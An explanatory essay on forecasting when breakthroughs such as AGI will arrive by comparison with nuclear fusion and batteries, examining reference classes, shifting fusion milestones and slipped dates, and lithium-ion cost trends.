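# Estimating how long a breakthrough will take by comparing it with fusion, batteries and other technologies

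## Why people compare AI with fusion and batteries

People often estimate when advanced artificial intelligence will arrive by comparing it with earlier technologies. They usually mean artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do almost any intellectual task a person can. Forecasters have no earlier arrivals of AGI to count, so they look at how long other inventions took. They use nuclear fusion, the joining of light atomic nuclei that powers the Sun, as the example of a breakthrough that researchers keep promising and never deliver. Batteries are their example of steady improvement, where widely announced leaps come late or not at all.

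One participant in the online debate argued that AGI is at least as far away as commercial fusion power, and probably a good deal further. On this view, physicists fully understand the laws that govern fusion, scientists agree that an existing reactor design would work, and an international consortium is spending tens of billions of dollars to build it. AGI researchers, by contrast, share no theory of how such a system would work or whether it could, most of them doubt that existing designs would get there at any size, and the largest projects cost tens of millions of dollars, which people already call too much. The same participant gave fusion less than an even chance of producing net energy by 2035, the target date of the consortium's reactor, ITER, which would put AGI beyond the mid-2030s as well. The figure for AI spending is years out of date, but the argument rests mainly on the lack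 of any AGI counterpart to the known equations of fusion.

People still make shorter versions of the comparison. World of Weird Things' *how do you build the everything machine?* (2025) opens with the joke that fusion is always 20 years away and applies it to AGI. *The Singularity has been postponed* (October 2026), by the economist John Quiggin, has the subtitle "Like fusion power, superhuman AI is 20 years away". Most of the piece is a book review he wrote in 2005, which he reprinted because it already dealt with nearly all of the claims now in the news.

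### The joke, and the habit behind it

Nobody seems to know who first joked that fusion is always some number of years away. Gizmodo's *Why Is Fusion Energy Always ’10 Years Away’?*, updated in May 2026, looked for the origin without success, but it did find one researcher's recollection from the 1960s that fusion was 50 years off, and a 1986 conference panel that put it 25 to 30 years off. Both forecasts point to the 2010s, so the predicted date hardly moved between them, and it passed without fusion arriving. The number in the joke also varies. It is 10 in Gizmodo's headline, 20 for Quiggin, and 30 for the physicist Carlos Paz-Soldan in *Why Fusion was Always 30 Years Away*.

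Vague dates like these are common far outside fusion. Slate's *When Is That Breakthrough Technology Coming?* (2017) lists 81 forecasts, taken from press releases and technology articles, of things to come in "five to 10 years". They date from 1987 to July 2017 and include liquid fuel from coal, an anti-seasickness device, tires made from dandelion latex and snake-like rescue robots. Slate argues that the phrase suits forecasters because five to ten years is close enough to excite an audience and far enough off that almost nobody will come back to check.

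Slate warned that the sample was too small for firm conclusions. The journalists also selected statements because they contained a stock phrase or something close to it. They did not count how many came true, so the list is evidence that people habitually use the phrase but can't provide a success rate.

Slate said one of its most striking findings was that forecasters repeatedly confuse the invention of a device with its widespread adoption. In 2014 Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook said that virtual reality could take five to ten years to become commonplace. By 2017 anyone could buy a headset, but at about $360 most people did not. In 1997 Stuart Skorman expected people to download films straight to their televisions within five to ten years, and expected Reel.com to be among the first companies to sell them. Film downloads did arrive, but without Reel.com, so Skorman gained little from his prediction.

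### Three questions inside one comparison

People who compare AI with fusion may mean that breakthroughs of this kind take a very long time, or that nobody should believe the dates experts give. People who compare it with batteries may be talking about how fast a technology improves once it works. Evidence about one of these claims can be nearly useless for judging another.

One reason people compare AI with fusion is to estimate how long a breakthrough will take. The argument about fusion's equations does this by inferring from the state of each field which technology will come sooner. The history of other inventions is the natural evidence for such estimates, but it is hard to interpret. Fusion has taken many decades, but Paz-Soldan, who directs Columbia University's fusion research center, attributes much of the delay to funding. Budgets surged with the energy crisis of the 1970s and collapsed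 when energy prices fell in the late 1980s, and the American program then stagnated for twenty years. If that is right, the decades spent on fusion overstate how long the problem would have taken with steady funding. Paz-Soldan is not a neutral source, since the same piece asks for more funding, but Carlos Romero Talamás, who runs a fusion company, gave Gizmodo a similar account. He said the optimistic dates assumed adequate and sustained funding, which did not come.

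The joke is about whether to trust forecasters, who have erred in both directions. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recalls that Ernest Rutherford, a Nobel laureate, dismissed the idea of useful power from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Days later, Leo Szilard conceived of the neutron chain reaction, the process that nuclear power stations run on. The writer Arthur C. Clarke studied experts who wrongly declared inventions impossible, but his own predictions were too optimistic. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) compares them with the world of 2020 and lists fusion power, weather control and planetary colonies among the things still missing. Even Slate's list includes a forecast that was too cautious. When David Churchill was asked in 2017 how soon AI would beat a professional at the video game StarCraft, he said five to ten years, then added that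 most Go experts would have said the same about their game a month before the program AlphaGo appeared. This record is a much stronger reason to widen the range of dates than to push every date later.

The comparison with batteries is about the speed of improvement, and it gives evidence to both optimists and sceptics. Scientific American's *Solid-state batteries have reached a make-or-break moment* (September 2026) opens with Tim Holme, co-founder of the battery company QuantumScape, who sees a headline about a revolutionary battery roughly once a week. "And approximately zero of those have come true," he says. QuantumScape itself has spent 15 years and run up a deficit of more than $3.9 billion working on solid-state batteries, which replace most or all of the flammable liquid in a normal cell with a solid.

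Ordinary lithium-ion cells meanwhile went from a laboratory at Exxon in the 1970s to Sony's camcorders and then into electric cars, which made up close to 30 percent of new cars sold worldwide last year. They are still improving. Typical lithium-ion cells store at most about 250 watt-hours per kilogram, but those with silicon in one electrode can already reach 400. That matches the selling point of solid-state cells, which have not yet reached the market at scale. Factorial Energy, one of QuantumScape's rivals, claims 391 watt-hours per kilogram for its solid-state cell.

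A forecast can give a date for a breakthrough on the condition that a technology keeps improving. In 2016 Matt Redifer, chief engineer of an electric aircraft project, said that such an aircraft might become commercially possible in five to ten years if batteries kept gaining energy density as fast as they had over the previous decade. To judge that claim, one would first check the trend in batteries, because the claim depends little on Redifer's skill as a forecaster.

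### What a forecast has to state

Every dated forecast has a *horizon*, the number of years between the forecast and the date it names. In April 2017, Uber said it planned to launch a full-scale network of flying cars in 2023, a horizon of six years.

A forecast also has a *milestone*, the event whose date the forecaster is predicting. Toyota expects solid-state cells to start appearing in its cars within two years. Halle Cheeseman, a battery scientist, guesses that they will reach mainstream electric cars by the early 2030s. Both forecasts could be right despite the different dates, because a first appearance and mainstream use are different milestones.

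A forecast's *slip* is how much later its predicted date becomes as time passes. Shutaro Takeda of Kyoto University, who also co-founded a fusion company, reviewed 45 publications and told Gizmodo that twenty years ago scientists expected fusion in 28.3 years, and that they now expect it in 17.8. If the earlier date had held, only 8.3 years would remain, so the date has slipped by 9.5 years in twenty, or a little under half a year per year. If fusion were always the same distance away, the slip would be a full year per year.

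AGI is an unusually troublesome milestone because people disagree about what it means. OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In *The Myth of AGI*, Hanna and Bender (2025) quote this definition and object that the term has no precise meaning, and that its many definitions tend to suit the people trying to build it. They are hostile critics of the industry, but the events of 2026 support their complaint about vagueness. In September, OpenAI said that AGI may have arrived or become imminent with its model Astra. The journalist George Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, notes that by some older definitions it arrived several years ago. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued in 2023 that it had already arrived, because language models could do things nobody had directly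 trained them to do. Joscha Bach, one of the researchers who took up the idea early, still does not call these systems AGI, because he thinks a truly intelligent system should not need to consume the whole internet in order to learn. These people agree on many facts about the systems but would still date AGI years apart. A forecast of "AGI by 2035" is therefore of little use without a definition, because it cannot be proved wrong.

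### The inside view and the outside view

Forecasters can estimate a date from the details of the project at hand, called the *inside view*, or from what happened in similar past cases, called the *outside view*. LessWrong's *inside outside view* gives the example of someone who can finish a fifth of a task each day, and so expects on the inside view to need five days. If that person's earlier tasks all ended just before the deadline, and this deadline is 30 days away, the outside view gives about 30 days.

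The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who coined the terms "inside view" and "outside view" with Amos Tversky, learned the difference on a project of his own. In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, he recounts assembling a team in Israel in the 1970s to write a high-school course on judgment and decision making. After about a year of weekly meetings, the team had a detailed outline and a couple of chapters. Kahneman asked everyone to write down privately how long a finished draft would take, and the answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years.

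He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curricula, how other teams had fared from the same point. Fox said that around 40 percent had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. He also rated the present team slightly below average. Fox already knew about these cases when he gave his own earlier estimate, which was as hopeful as everyone else's. The team carried on anyway and finished the book eight years later, but nobody ever used it.

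The other curriculum teams were Fox's *reference class*, the set of past cases from which a forecaster takes a base rate. A *base rate* is the share of those cases in which the event happened, and it depends on the time allowed. By Fox's account, about 60 percent of the teams finished within ten years but none finished within two, so the base rate for the date Kahneman's colleagues had in mind was zero.

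Kahneman blames the team's error partly on extrapolating from the chapters it had already written, which were the easy ones and came when enthusiasm was highest. He also blames its failure to allow for trouble that nobody could have listed in advance, such as illnesses, divorces and disputes with officials. Each was unlikely, but something was likely to go wrong. The other teams had run into such trouble too, so their completion times already included the delays. The outside view is attractive mainly because it allows for obstacles that the forecaster cannot name.

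Kahneman recommends starting from the base rate and then using the details of the case to move the estimate up or down, as Fox's low rating of the team should have done. He calls the close match between Fox's figures and the eight years a fluke, and says that the method works only "if the reference class is properly chosen". EA Forum's *Inside vs. outside view* equates the outside view with forecasting from a reference class, but notes that people now use "inside view" and "outside view" for other contrasts as well. An appeal to "the outside view" may therefore have no counted cases behind it. The fusion argument, for example, brings in another technology but relies on the details of both fields rather than on how any set of past projects turned out.

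Fox had an obvious reference class because curriculum teams resemble one another. AGI has no obvious reference class, and a forecaster who compares it with overdue inventions will get a different estimate from one who compares it with inventions that improved on schedule.

A forecaster therefore starts by defining the milestone and looking for a measured trend toward it, then chooses comparison technologies and uses their histories to estimate a probability. Next, the forecaster checks how often ten-year forecasts have come true and how accurate forecasts about AI have been. It makes sense to combine the results into a range of dates only after these checks.

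## Fixing the milestone and reading past dates for fusion power

The claim that fusion is 20 years away can't be judged true or false unless the speaker says which milestone they mean. In *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy*, Shankland (2026), who writes for Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS), the best-funded company in the field, says that one machine in the world has already achieved net fusion energy. John Holdren, a plasma physicist by training and formerly President Obama's science adviser, argues in the Belfer Center's *Notes on the Recent Hype about Imminence of Commercial Fusion Energy* (2024) that nearly seventy years of research have not yet produced a true energy gain. Both are right about the same results from the same laser in California, because CFS counts only the laser light that reaches the fuel, while Holdren counts all the electricity the machine consumes.

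### Four different milestones

Most fusion experiments try to join deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, because this reaction is much easier to achieve than any other. The fuel must be so hot that it becomes a plasma, a gas of electrically charged particles, which would cool as soon as it touched a wall. Physicists confine the plasma in two main ways. In magnetic confinement, magnetic fields hold it away from the walls, usually inside a doughnut-shaped machine called a tokamak. In inertial confinement, lasers crush a tiny pellet of fuel so fast that it burns before it can fly apart.

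The easiest milestone is Q above 1, where Q is the energy that fusion releases divided by the energy that reaches the fuel. In a tokamak, the energy reaching the fuel is counted as the heat that goes into the plasma, and in a laser experiment as the light that hits the target. CFS uses "net fusion energy" to mean Q above 1.

Electricity breakeven is much harder. The fusion reactions must release enough energy to generate at least as much electricity as the whole machine draws. After that, a plant has to send power to a grid for months at a time instead of seconds. Finally, a competitive plant has to sell its power at a price that leads customers to choose it over the alternatives.

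Holdren's figures for the Joint European Torus (JET), a tokamak in England, show how far apart the first two milestones are. In late 2023 JET released 69.3 megajoules of fusion energy over six seconds, an average of 11.6 megawatts. Its operators put 35 megawatts of heat into the plasma, so Q was about 0.33, a factor of three short of 1. But JET drew about 500 megawatts of electricity. Neutrons carry 80 percent of the energy from the deuterium-tritium reaction, and Holdren thinks a plant could turn at most half of that into electricity. He allows 90 percent for the rest, which charged helium nuclei carry. At those rates, 11.6 megawatts of fusion would yield about 7 megawatts of electricity, so JET fell short of electricity breakeven by a factor of about 70. Part of that gap comes from JET's copper magnets, which use much more power than the superconducting magnets in newer machines.

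The laser in California belongs to the National Ignition Facility (NIF) at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. Its best shot, in April 2025, released 8.6 megajoules. The laser delivers roughly 2 megajoules to the target, so Q was above 4, more than four times the break-even value of 1. The next milestone is to produce as much electricity as the shot uses. Holdren generously converts the 8.6 megajoules into 5 megajoules of electricity and finds that this is about an eightieth of the electricity used, which implies an input of around 400 megajoules.

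Officials and journalists often confuse fusion output relative to the energy in the laser light with output relative to the total energy used. When NIF first reached a Q above 1, in December 2022, the US energy secretary presented the result as a step toward commercial fusion within a decade. Gilinsky (2024) objected in *What’s fueling the commercial fusion hype?* that she had left out the energy needed to make the laser beams, and that the fusion output was only about one percent of the total input. Kaufman, in *‘It’ll take more’: CFS nets another $1B to chase nuclear fusion dream*, describes a 2021 NIF shot as yielding about 70 percent of the power it took to charge and fire the laser. That cannot be right if a better shot a year later yielded only about one percent. The 70 percent must refer to the laser light alone.

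Anyone who dates "breakeven" has to decide whether a calculated result counts. In the late 1990s the team behind JT-60, a Japanese tokamak, reported five watts out for every four watts in. Fumento (2017), in *State of the Union*, quotes the writer Charles Seife as explaining that the machine had run on deuterium alone, and that the figure was a calculation of what it would have produced with tritium added.

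### What 45 publications predicted

The figures of 28.3 and 17.8 years that Takeda gave to Gizmodo come from *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?* (Takeda, Keeley and Managi, 2023), a review of past statements about fusion. The researchers searched three academic databases for works on fusion that used phrases such as "years away", and followed references from one work to the next. They preferred peer-reviewed articles but also accepted government reports, conference papers and opinion pieces. They found 45 publications from 1985 to 2022.

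The researchers took from each publication the estimated number of years until fusion power, using the midpoint when it gave a range. They sorted the estimates by milestone, either the first demonstration plant to send power to a grid or the first commercial plant, and judged from context when a publication did not make clear which it meant. They concluded that fusion was estimated to be 19.3 years away thirty years ago, 28.3 years away twenty years ago, 27.8 years away ten years ago and 17.8 years away now.

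Adding each horizon to its year gives the implied date of a demonstration plant, which was about 2011 for scientists in 1992, about 2030 for those in 2002, and about 2040 for those in both 2012 and 2022. The date slipped by 19 years in the first decade, by nine and a half in the second and not at all in the third. On the face of it, this is good evidence that the joke, which implies a slip of ten years per decade, understated the slip in the 1990s and has overstated it since 2012.

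The evidence is weaker than it looks because the four numbers are points on a curve that Takeda and colleagues fitted to all the statements about demonstration plants, not averages of what scientists said in those years. Their list has no such statement from 1992 or 2002. It has only one from before 2000, a 1989 remark that fusion was 10 or 20 years away, so the 19.3 years depends heavily on that one remark.

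Takeda and colleagues also fitted straight lines to test whether fusion has come steadily closer. The expected wait fell by 2.5 years per decade for a demonstration plant and by 4.3 years per decade for a commercial plant. Neither result is statistically significant. If there were no trend, chance would produce a slope at least this steep about 21 percent of the time for demonstration plants and 17 percent of the time for commercial ones. The lines account for less than 8 percent of the variation in expected waits. The paper's discussion is inconsistent about which slope is steeper, naming demonstration plants in one sentence and commercial plants in the next. The second sentence matches the regression table.

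The curves fit better, with p-values of about 0.017 and 0.004. Takeda and colleagues argue from this that progress has accelerated since about 2010. A curve always fits at least as well as a straight line, so the better fit alone is weak evidence, but the low p-values suggest that the stated horizons grew longer and then shorter.

Scientists' actual expectations may not have done the same, since many of the statements are not forecasts. By a plain reading of the list, 11 of the 26 entries for commercial plants just repeat some form of the joke. One is a 2011 book by the physicist Francis Chen, which Takeda and colleagues entered as a forecast of 50 years, although Chen wrote it partly to dispel the notion that fusion is always 50 years away. They defend the practice by arguing that a writer can choose which version of the joke to quote, and that the choice reveals the writer's own outlook.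 But the number in the joke has fallen over time, from 50 years in every version listed from 1996 to 2011, to 40 in those from 2014 and 2015, and 30 in those from 2018 onward. Part of the apparent recovery in confidence is therefore a change in how people tell the joke.

The entries also use different milestones. Takeda and colleagues counted one from 2020 as 15 years to a demonstration plant, but it refers to the first burning plasma, a laboratory result expected in 2035 at the earliest. They acknowledge that their review was not systematic and that many of the statements were opinions. The review is useful mainly as a collection of dated quotations that anyone can now check.

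### Scoring the dates that have come due

Nine of the 45 entries fall due by the end of 2026, using the midpoint of each range. No fusion plant of any kind had supplied a grid by then, so most of the nine are easy to score.

| Year of statement | What the writer expected | Due | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Commercial fusion "always seems" 25 or 30 years away | 2011–2016 | Missed, if it was a forecast |
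| 1989 | Fusion energy 10 or 20 years away | 1999–2009 | Missed |
| 1989 | Large-scale commercial use in 2015 at the earliest, probably 2030 or later | 2015 or later | Correct so far |
| 1991 | A payoff 30 years away | 2021 | Missed |
| 2000 | Fusion power at least 25 years away | 2025 or later | Correct |
| 2005 | A demonstration plant operating in 2025 | 2025 | Missed |
| 2006 | Plant design complete within 20 years | 2026 | Missed |
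| 2006 | Commercial fusion at least 20 years away | 2026 or later | Correct |
| 2016 | Commercial fusion electricity probably 10 years away | 2026 | Missed |

The six writers who named a date were all wrong, while the three who gave only a minimum were right. Two of the six dates should carry little weight, because the 1986 entry reports the joke and the 1991 entry is a passing remark in an article about the politics of research. The other four are real forecasts, and all of them were too early.

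In a count made in 2026, every short forecast in the collection was too optimistic, but this doesn't mean that fusion forecasts always fail. Forecasts with short horizons come due first, so the count includes the hopeful ten-year claim from 2016 but leaves out the cautious 1992 estimate of 40 or 50 years. Some of the 36 entries that are still open may turn out to be right.

Dates from outside the review follow the same pattern. In 1968 the physicist David Rose thought that full-scale development could begin within five years and that fusion might reach the grid 20 to 30 years after that, which would mean between 1993 and 2003. When Temming revisited this forecast in 2018, in *50 years on, nuclear fusion still hasn’t delivered clean energy*, optimists expected the first plants no sooner than 2040. A 1980 US law set a goal of operating a demonstration plant at the turn of the century, though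 a goal is not quite a prediction. In 2014 the aerospace company Lockheed Martin announced plans for a compact reactor, with a test machine in one year, a prototype in five and a working device within five more. Fumento reports that by 2017 the project had not got much beyond an early experiment, and no such device was working in 2024.

NIF is the one case in which the event eventually happened. Its managers aimed for ignition, a self-sustaining reaction in the fuel, in 2010 and then in 2012. They missed both dates, and in 2016 the US Department of Energy described ignition as a question of if, not when. A writer for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum had already dismissed the facility as a white elephant. In 2022, NIF got more energy out of its fuel than the lasers put in. The managers' dates were about ten years too early, but it would also have been wrong to conclude from the missed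 dates that ignition would never happen.

### Why the dates slipped

NIF's delay was largely due to physics. The laser was running, but the pellets did not burn as expected. In 2013, when headlines announced a breakthrough, a shot released 14 kilojoules, less than a hundredth of the 1.8 megajoules in the laser pulse.

ITER, the international tokamak under construction in France, has slipped for different reasons. Its member governments founded the project in 2006 and, according to Gilinsky, expected to complete it in 2016. Physics World lists later start dates of 2019, 2020 and 2025, and a 2024 schedule that moved the start to 2034. The date therefore slipped 18 years in 18 years, leaving the start ten years away in 2024, as it had been in 2006.

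But the managers changed the milestone along with the date. ITER (2024) explains that the first plasma planned for 2025 would have been a brief, low-energy test of little scientific value. In 2034 they intend to start with a more complete machine and go straight into 27 months of research. The later stages have moved much less than the start:

| Stage | Date in the 2016 schedule | Date in the 2024 schedule | Slip in years |
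|---|---|---|---|
| First operation | 2025 | 2034 | 9 |
| Full magnetic energy | 2033 | 2036 | 3 |
| Operation with deuterium alone | 2035 | 2035 | 0 |
| Operation with deuterium and tritium | 2035 | 2039 | 4 |

Depending on the milestone, ITER slipped nine years between these schedules or did not slip at all. The last row matters most for energy gain, because ITER's main aim, a Q of 10, requires tritium. That milestone slipped four years in eight, or half a year per year. The longer record is worse, since Fumento gives an older date of 2023 for full fusion, which brings the total slip to 16 years.

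In a presentation on the new schedule, Alain Becoulet of ITER listed the causes of the delay as late deliveries, quality problems, issues with the regulator, Covid and "unrealistic plans". Nuclear Engineering International adds that a first plasma in 2025 would have meant running the machine with known defects. The managers also replaced the planned beryllium lining with tungsten. These are ordinary problems for a very large construction project, and almost none of them concern whether the plasma will perform as expected.

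Materials and fuel pose a third set of problems. The neutrons from deuterium-tritium fusion quickly weaken most structural materials and make many metals intensely radioactive. Holdren suspects that a plant might need to replace parts too often to ever be profitable, and the radioactivity would make every repair harder. Tritium is very rare in nature, so a plant would have to make its own by surrounding the plasma with lithium, which the neutrons would turn into tritium. Tritium is also radioactive, and because it is a form of hydrogen, it escapes easily.

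A laser plant would have these difficulties and others. NIF fires two shots on a good day, while Holdren thinks a power plant would need about ten per second, which is more than 400,000 times as many. NIF's fuel pellets cost around $10,000 each when he last checked, and a power plant could afford only a few cents each.

In the fusion industry's own survey for 2026, companies ranked neutron-resistant materials, power efficiency and making enough tritium as the top longer-term challenges, according to World Nuclear News' *Fusion industry raised USD4.5 billion in past year, report says* (2026). Materials and tritium explain few of the delays so far, because no machine has run long enough for them to matter, but they are a reason to expect further delays after someone reaches electricity breakeven.

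### How far money excuses the misses

Many fusion researchers, including Paz-Soldan, blame the missed dates on the collapse in funding after energy prices fell in the late 1980s.

The best-known document behind this argument is a 1976 plan by the US Energy Research and Development Administration, which laid out five funding paths. Higher annual spending would lead to a demonstration plant sooner, and the lowest path would never lead to one. Advocates often cite the plan because American budgets later fell to about the level of the lowest path. On this reading, the forecast dates depended on funding that the government did not provide, so missing them does not show that the forecast was wrong.

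This is a fair defense of forecasts made before the budget cuts, such as the goal in the 1980 law, but not of later ones. The writer who in 2005 expected a demonstration plant by 2025 had already seen well over a decade of low budgets, and the one who in 2016 expected commercial electricity within ten years had seen more. Nobody can test the 1976 plan's dates for its faster paths, because no government followed those paths. The dates may have been as optimistic as everyone else's.

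Well-funded projects have also been late. NIF cost at least $4 billion against a plan of $1 billion, and reached its goal a decade late. By 2017 the estimated cost of ITER had risen fourfold to 20 billion euros. Gilinsky puts total American spending on fusion at $35 billion, and contrasts it with Enrico Fermi's first controlled fission reaction in 1942, which cost about $50 million in today's money. More money would probably have brought fusion closer, but it is unlikely that most of the predicted dates would have been met. Anyone who forecasts a date for a publicly funded technology is also forecasting its budget, so a missed date is still a forecasting error even if funding fell short.

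### Whether measured progress stalled

If money was the main obstacle, the experiments should have stopped improving some time after the cuts. Physicists can check this using the Lawson criterion, a measure of progress that does not depend on forecasts. It gives the combination of density, temperature and heat retention that a plasma needs to reach a given Q.

A steady plasma must gain as much heat as it loses. The helium nuclei produced by fusion stay inside the magnetic field and heat the plasma with a fifth of the fusion power, while the neutrons escape. Operators supply the rest of the heat it needs from outside, and by the definition of Q this heating power equals the fusion power divided by Q. The plasma loses its stored heat over a typical period called the confinement time, τ.

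Fusion power rises with the square of the density, n, because two nuclei have to meet for each reaction. Stored heat rises only in proportion to n. Setting the gains equal to the losses at a fixed temperature therefore gives

n × τ = C ÷ (1/5 + 1/Q)

where C is a number that depends on the temperature. For a Q of 1 the bracket is 1.2, and for a Q of 10 it is 0.3, so the higher gain needs four times the density multiplied by confinement time. A plasma that needs no outside heating at all, for which 1/Q is zero, needs six times as much as a Q of 1. Physicists usually multiply both sides by the temperature as well and track the result, the triple product, as a single score for very different machines. Wurzel and Hsu (2021), in *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, use the criterion to compare experiments across the history of the field.

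In 1997 JET produced 16 megawatts of fusion power from 24 megawatts of heating, an energy gain (Q) of about 0.67. Its 2023 run released more energy in total, which is why Holdren calls it the best tokamak performance to date, but its Q was only half as high. No tokamak using real deuterium-tritium fuel has beaten the 1997 Q in the almost thirty years since. Kaufman notes that more than 150 tokamaks have operated since the 1960s and that none has shown a net energy gain.

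The fusion energy released per laser shot at the National Ignition Facility rose from 14 kilojoules in 2013 to about 3 megajoules in December 2022 and 8.6 megajoules in April 2025, an increase of roughly 600 times in 12 years.

The tokamak record fits the argument about money fairly well, allowing for a delay between funding and results. Construction of JET began in 1977, and the Princeton tokamak that set a power record in 1994 had been running since 1982, so the results of the 1990s came from machines that governments paid for before the cuts. ITER, the larger machine that should have followed, has not started operating. But it has had a treaty and a budget since 2006, and the causes that Becoulet lists for its latest delay do not include a lack of funds. Scarce money may explain why nobody built a bigger tokamak in the 1990s, but it does not explain ITER's later delays well.

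### The position in late 2026

The next attempt to pass a Q of 1 will probably come from CFS, a company that grew out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2018 and is assembling a tokamak called SPARC in Massachusetts. CFS expects SPARC to produce 50 to 100 megawatts of fusion power with a Q above 10, according to World Nuclear News' *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises a further USD1 billion* (2026). Phil Snyder, who leads plasma physics at the company, told Shankland that reaching a Q of 1 should not be extremely difficult for a machine designed for a Q of 10. The Lawson criterion supports this, since at the same temperature SPARC could reach a Q of 1 with a quarter of the designed value of density multiplied by confinement time.

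Shankland's article makes CFS's case for its own machine, but test results support part of that case. Outside physicists who reviewed the early design worried mostly about the new superconducting magnets. CFS has now tested 13 of the main ones with consistent results, but it cannot test the plasma in advance.

SPARC has slipped too, though not by much. A reader's comment beneath Gilinsky's article quotes an earlier report in *Nature*, in which Bob Mumgaard, the chief executive of CFS, said the machine would be running by the end of 2025. By January 2026, the company expected to have it nearly complete at the end of the year and to produce a first plasma in 2027 (Fortune, 2026). That summer, Mumgaard told reporters that the machine was about 80 percent complete and should come together in early to mid-2027, and that he expected to be able to show a net energy gain by then. That schedule leaves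 little time for the process Shankland describes, in which operators start with a gentle first plasma and gradually move to more powerful pulses. Given the delays in other fusion projects, a net gain in 2028 would not be surprising.

After that, CFS plans to build a power plant in Virginia called ARC, which would supply about 400 megawatts of electricity. World Nuclear News gives the date as the early 2030s, while Kaufman reports a target of 2030.

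Helion Energy, a company in Washington state, has promised fusion power sooner than almost anyone else. Neuhauser (2026), in *Helion's shifts goalpost on fusion energy*, traces how its promises have changed. Helion first said that its prototype, Polaris, could show net electricity as soon as 2024. In 2026 it lowered the goal to demonstrating electricity from fusion, which requires only converting some fusion energy into electricity, however much electricity the machine consumes. Helion said it made the change because the fusion industry had not defined "net electricity" well. Neuhauser replies that the term is in common use and means generating more electricity than the reactor consumes.

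Something similar happened to Orion, the commercial plant that Helion is building to supply Microsoft. In 2025 the company said the plant would begin supplying electricity in 2028. It now says on its website that Orion will begin "initial operations" that year, without defining the term, and a Helion executive told a conference that the plant will certainly not reach its full 50 megawatts in 2028. The date is still 2028, but the milestone has become easier, which a table of forecast dates would not show.

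Helion also faces doubts about its physics. Timothée Nicolas, a French plasma physicist, concluded that a machine like Polaris would probably not produce enough fusion energy to make up for its losses. Karl Lackner, in Germany, questioned whether the fuel nuclei could stay much hotter than the electrons around them, as the design requires. Helion answers that it can recover energy far more efficiently than older estimates suggest, and can finish before the fuel cools. It publishes less than its competitors, so outsiders find its reply hard to judge.

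ITER reports that it is keeping to the 2024 schedule and describes the past two years as its strongest so far, with all the superconducting magnets complete. Two years on schedule is encouraging, but the machine is not due to start for another eight years.

The Fusion Industry Association surveys private companies each year about when they expect results. In 2026, 71 percent of the 56 companies surveyed expected a plant to supply power by the 2030s. Physics World's *Private investment in fusion firms jumps by $4.5bn* (2026) took this as a sign of growing confidence, because just over two-thirds had expected power in that decade in the first survey, in 2021. The change is a few percentage points, and many of the companies are new. The article also left out the four surveys in between. Confidence has fallen since the latest of these, in 2025, when 84 percent expected grid power before the end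 of the 2030s, according to World Nuclear News' *Access to funding remains a major issue for fusion, says industry report*.

Even here the milestone is uncertain. Physics World says the question was about the first plant to deliver commercial electricity, while World Nuclear News says it was about a plant delivering power to the grid. A plant could easily supply the grid while losing a lot of money. "The 2030s" is also imprecise, since a company's expected date could slip from 2030 to 2039 without changing its answer.

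In a presentation with a more detailed timeline, the Fusion Industry Association (2024) expected scientific proof of concept in the mid-2020s, pilot plants operating in the early 2030s and commercial fusion spreading rapidly from the mid-2030s. If proof of concept means a Q above 1 in a private machine, the industry is already a little behind, because NIF is still the only facility to have reached that level.

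Holdren expects a much longer wait. He writes that he would bet against a successful commercial fusion reactor before 2050, though he admits that he has not followed the field closely since leaving the White House in 2017. But his record is better than most. In 1989 he chaired a government committee whose report said that large-scale commercial use would come in 2015 at the earliest and probably in 2030 or later. That forecast is one of the three in Takeda's list that have held up. In the thirty-five years since, his likely earliest date has moved about twenty years later.

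The companies have a financial interest in announcing early dates. Neuhauser says that bold claims helped Helion raise $1.5 billion. This incentive is a reason to discount the dates, but it does not show that they are wrong, and Holdren has no inside knowledge of the new machines.

The two sides disagree less than their dates suggest, because they are predicting different events. ARC could send power to Virginia in 2033 and Holdren could still win his bet, if the electricity cost too much for anyone to build a second plant. He expects cost to be a serious obstacle. Fusion fuel would be cheap, but so is the fuel for today's nuclear plants, whose power is expensive because the plants cost so much to build and maintain. The studies he worked on all found that it would be hard to make fusion power cheaper than fission power.

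A fair comparison of the forecasts would need CFS's date for a plant that competes without special support and Holdren's date for the first fusion power on a grid, but neither has given one. A Q above 1 from SPARC in 2027 would be the first new tokamak record in three decades, and it would make the company's later dates more believable. It would do less to change Holdren's mind, because he thinks the problems that remain after breakeven are not much easier than reaching it.

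## Looking for a measured trend, with batteries as the example

Forecasters have to rely heavily on opinion to estimate when a fusion plant will be built, because the best measured record, the energy gain of tokamaks, has not improved since 1997. Batteries offer better data. Analysts have tracked the price of lithium-ion cells since Sony first sold them in 1991, and a forecaster can extend that trend to estimate when manufacturers will reach a lower price. But solid-state and lithium-air cells have no price history to extend, and companies' target dates for them have slipped much as dates for fusion have.

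### From the laboratory to the car

A lithium-ion cell stores energy by moving lithium ions through a liquid from one electrode to the other, and releases it when they move back. In 1976 Stanley Whittingham of Exxon described a rechargeable cell with one electrode of titanium disulfide and one of metallic lithium. The cell worked, but metallic lithium tends to grow needles during charging, which can short-circuit a cell and start a fire. John Goodenough's group at Oxford found a better material for the positive electrode, lithium cobalt oxide, in 1980. In 1985 Akira Yoshino of the Japanese company Asahi Kasei replaced the metallic lithium with a form of carbon that holds the ions safely, and Sony began selling a cell of this type in 1991.

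Fifteen years passed between Exxon's cell and the first lasting product. Electric cars took longer. Tesla delivered its first sports car in 2008 and Nissan began selling the Leaf in 2010, but electric cars still make up well under half of new car sales worldwide.

In 1980, nobody could have used a trend to predict when the first commercial lithium-ion cell would arrive. The cells had no price yet, and they still needed a safe negative electrode, which chemists either had or did not have. Once the cells were on sale, their progress became much easier to forecast.

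### Price and energy density since 1991

Published figures for that progress used to differ widely. In *Re-examining rates of lithium-ion battery technology improvement and cost decline*, Ziegler and Trancik (2020) collected 90 data series on prices, output, patents and performance, traced them to their original sources where they could, and corrected prices for inflation. They found that the price of cells per kilowatt-hour of capacity fell by about 97 percent from 1991 to 2018, and by an average of 13 percent a year between 1992 and 2016.

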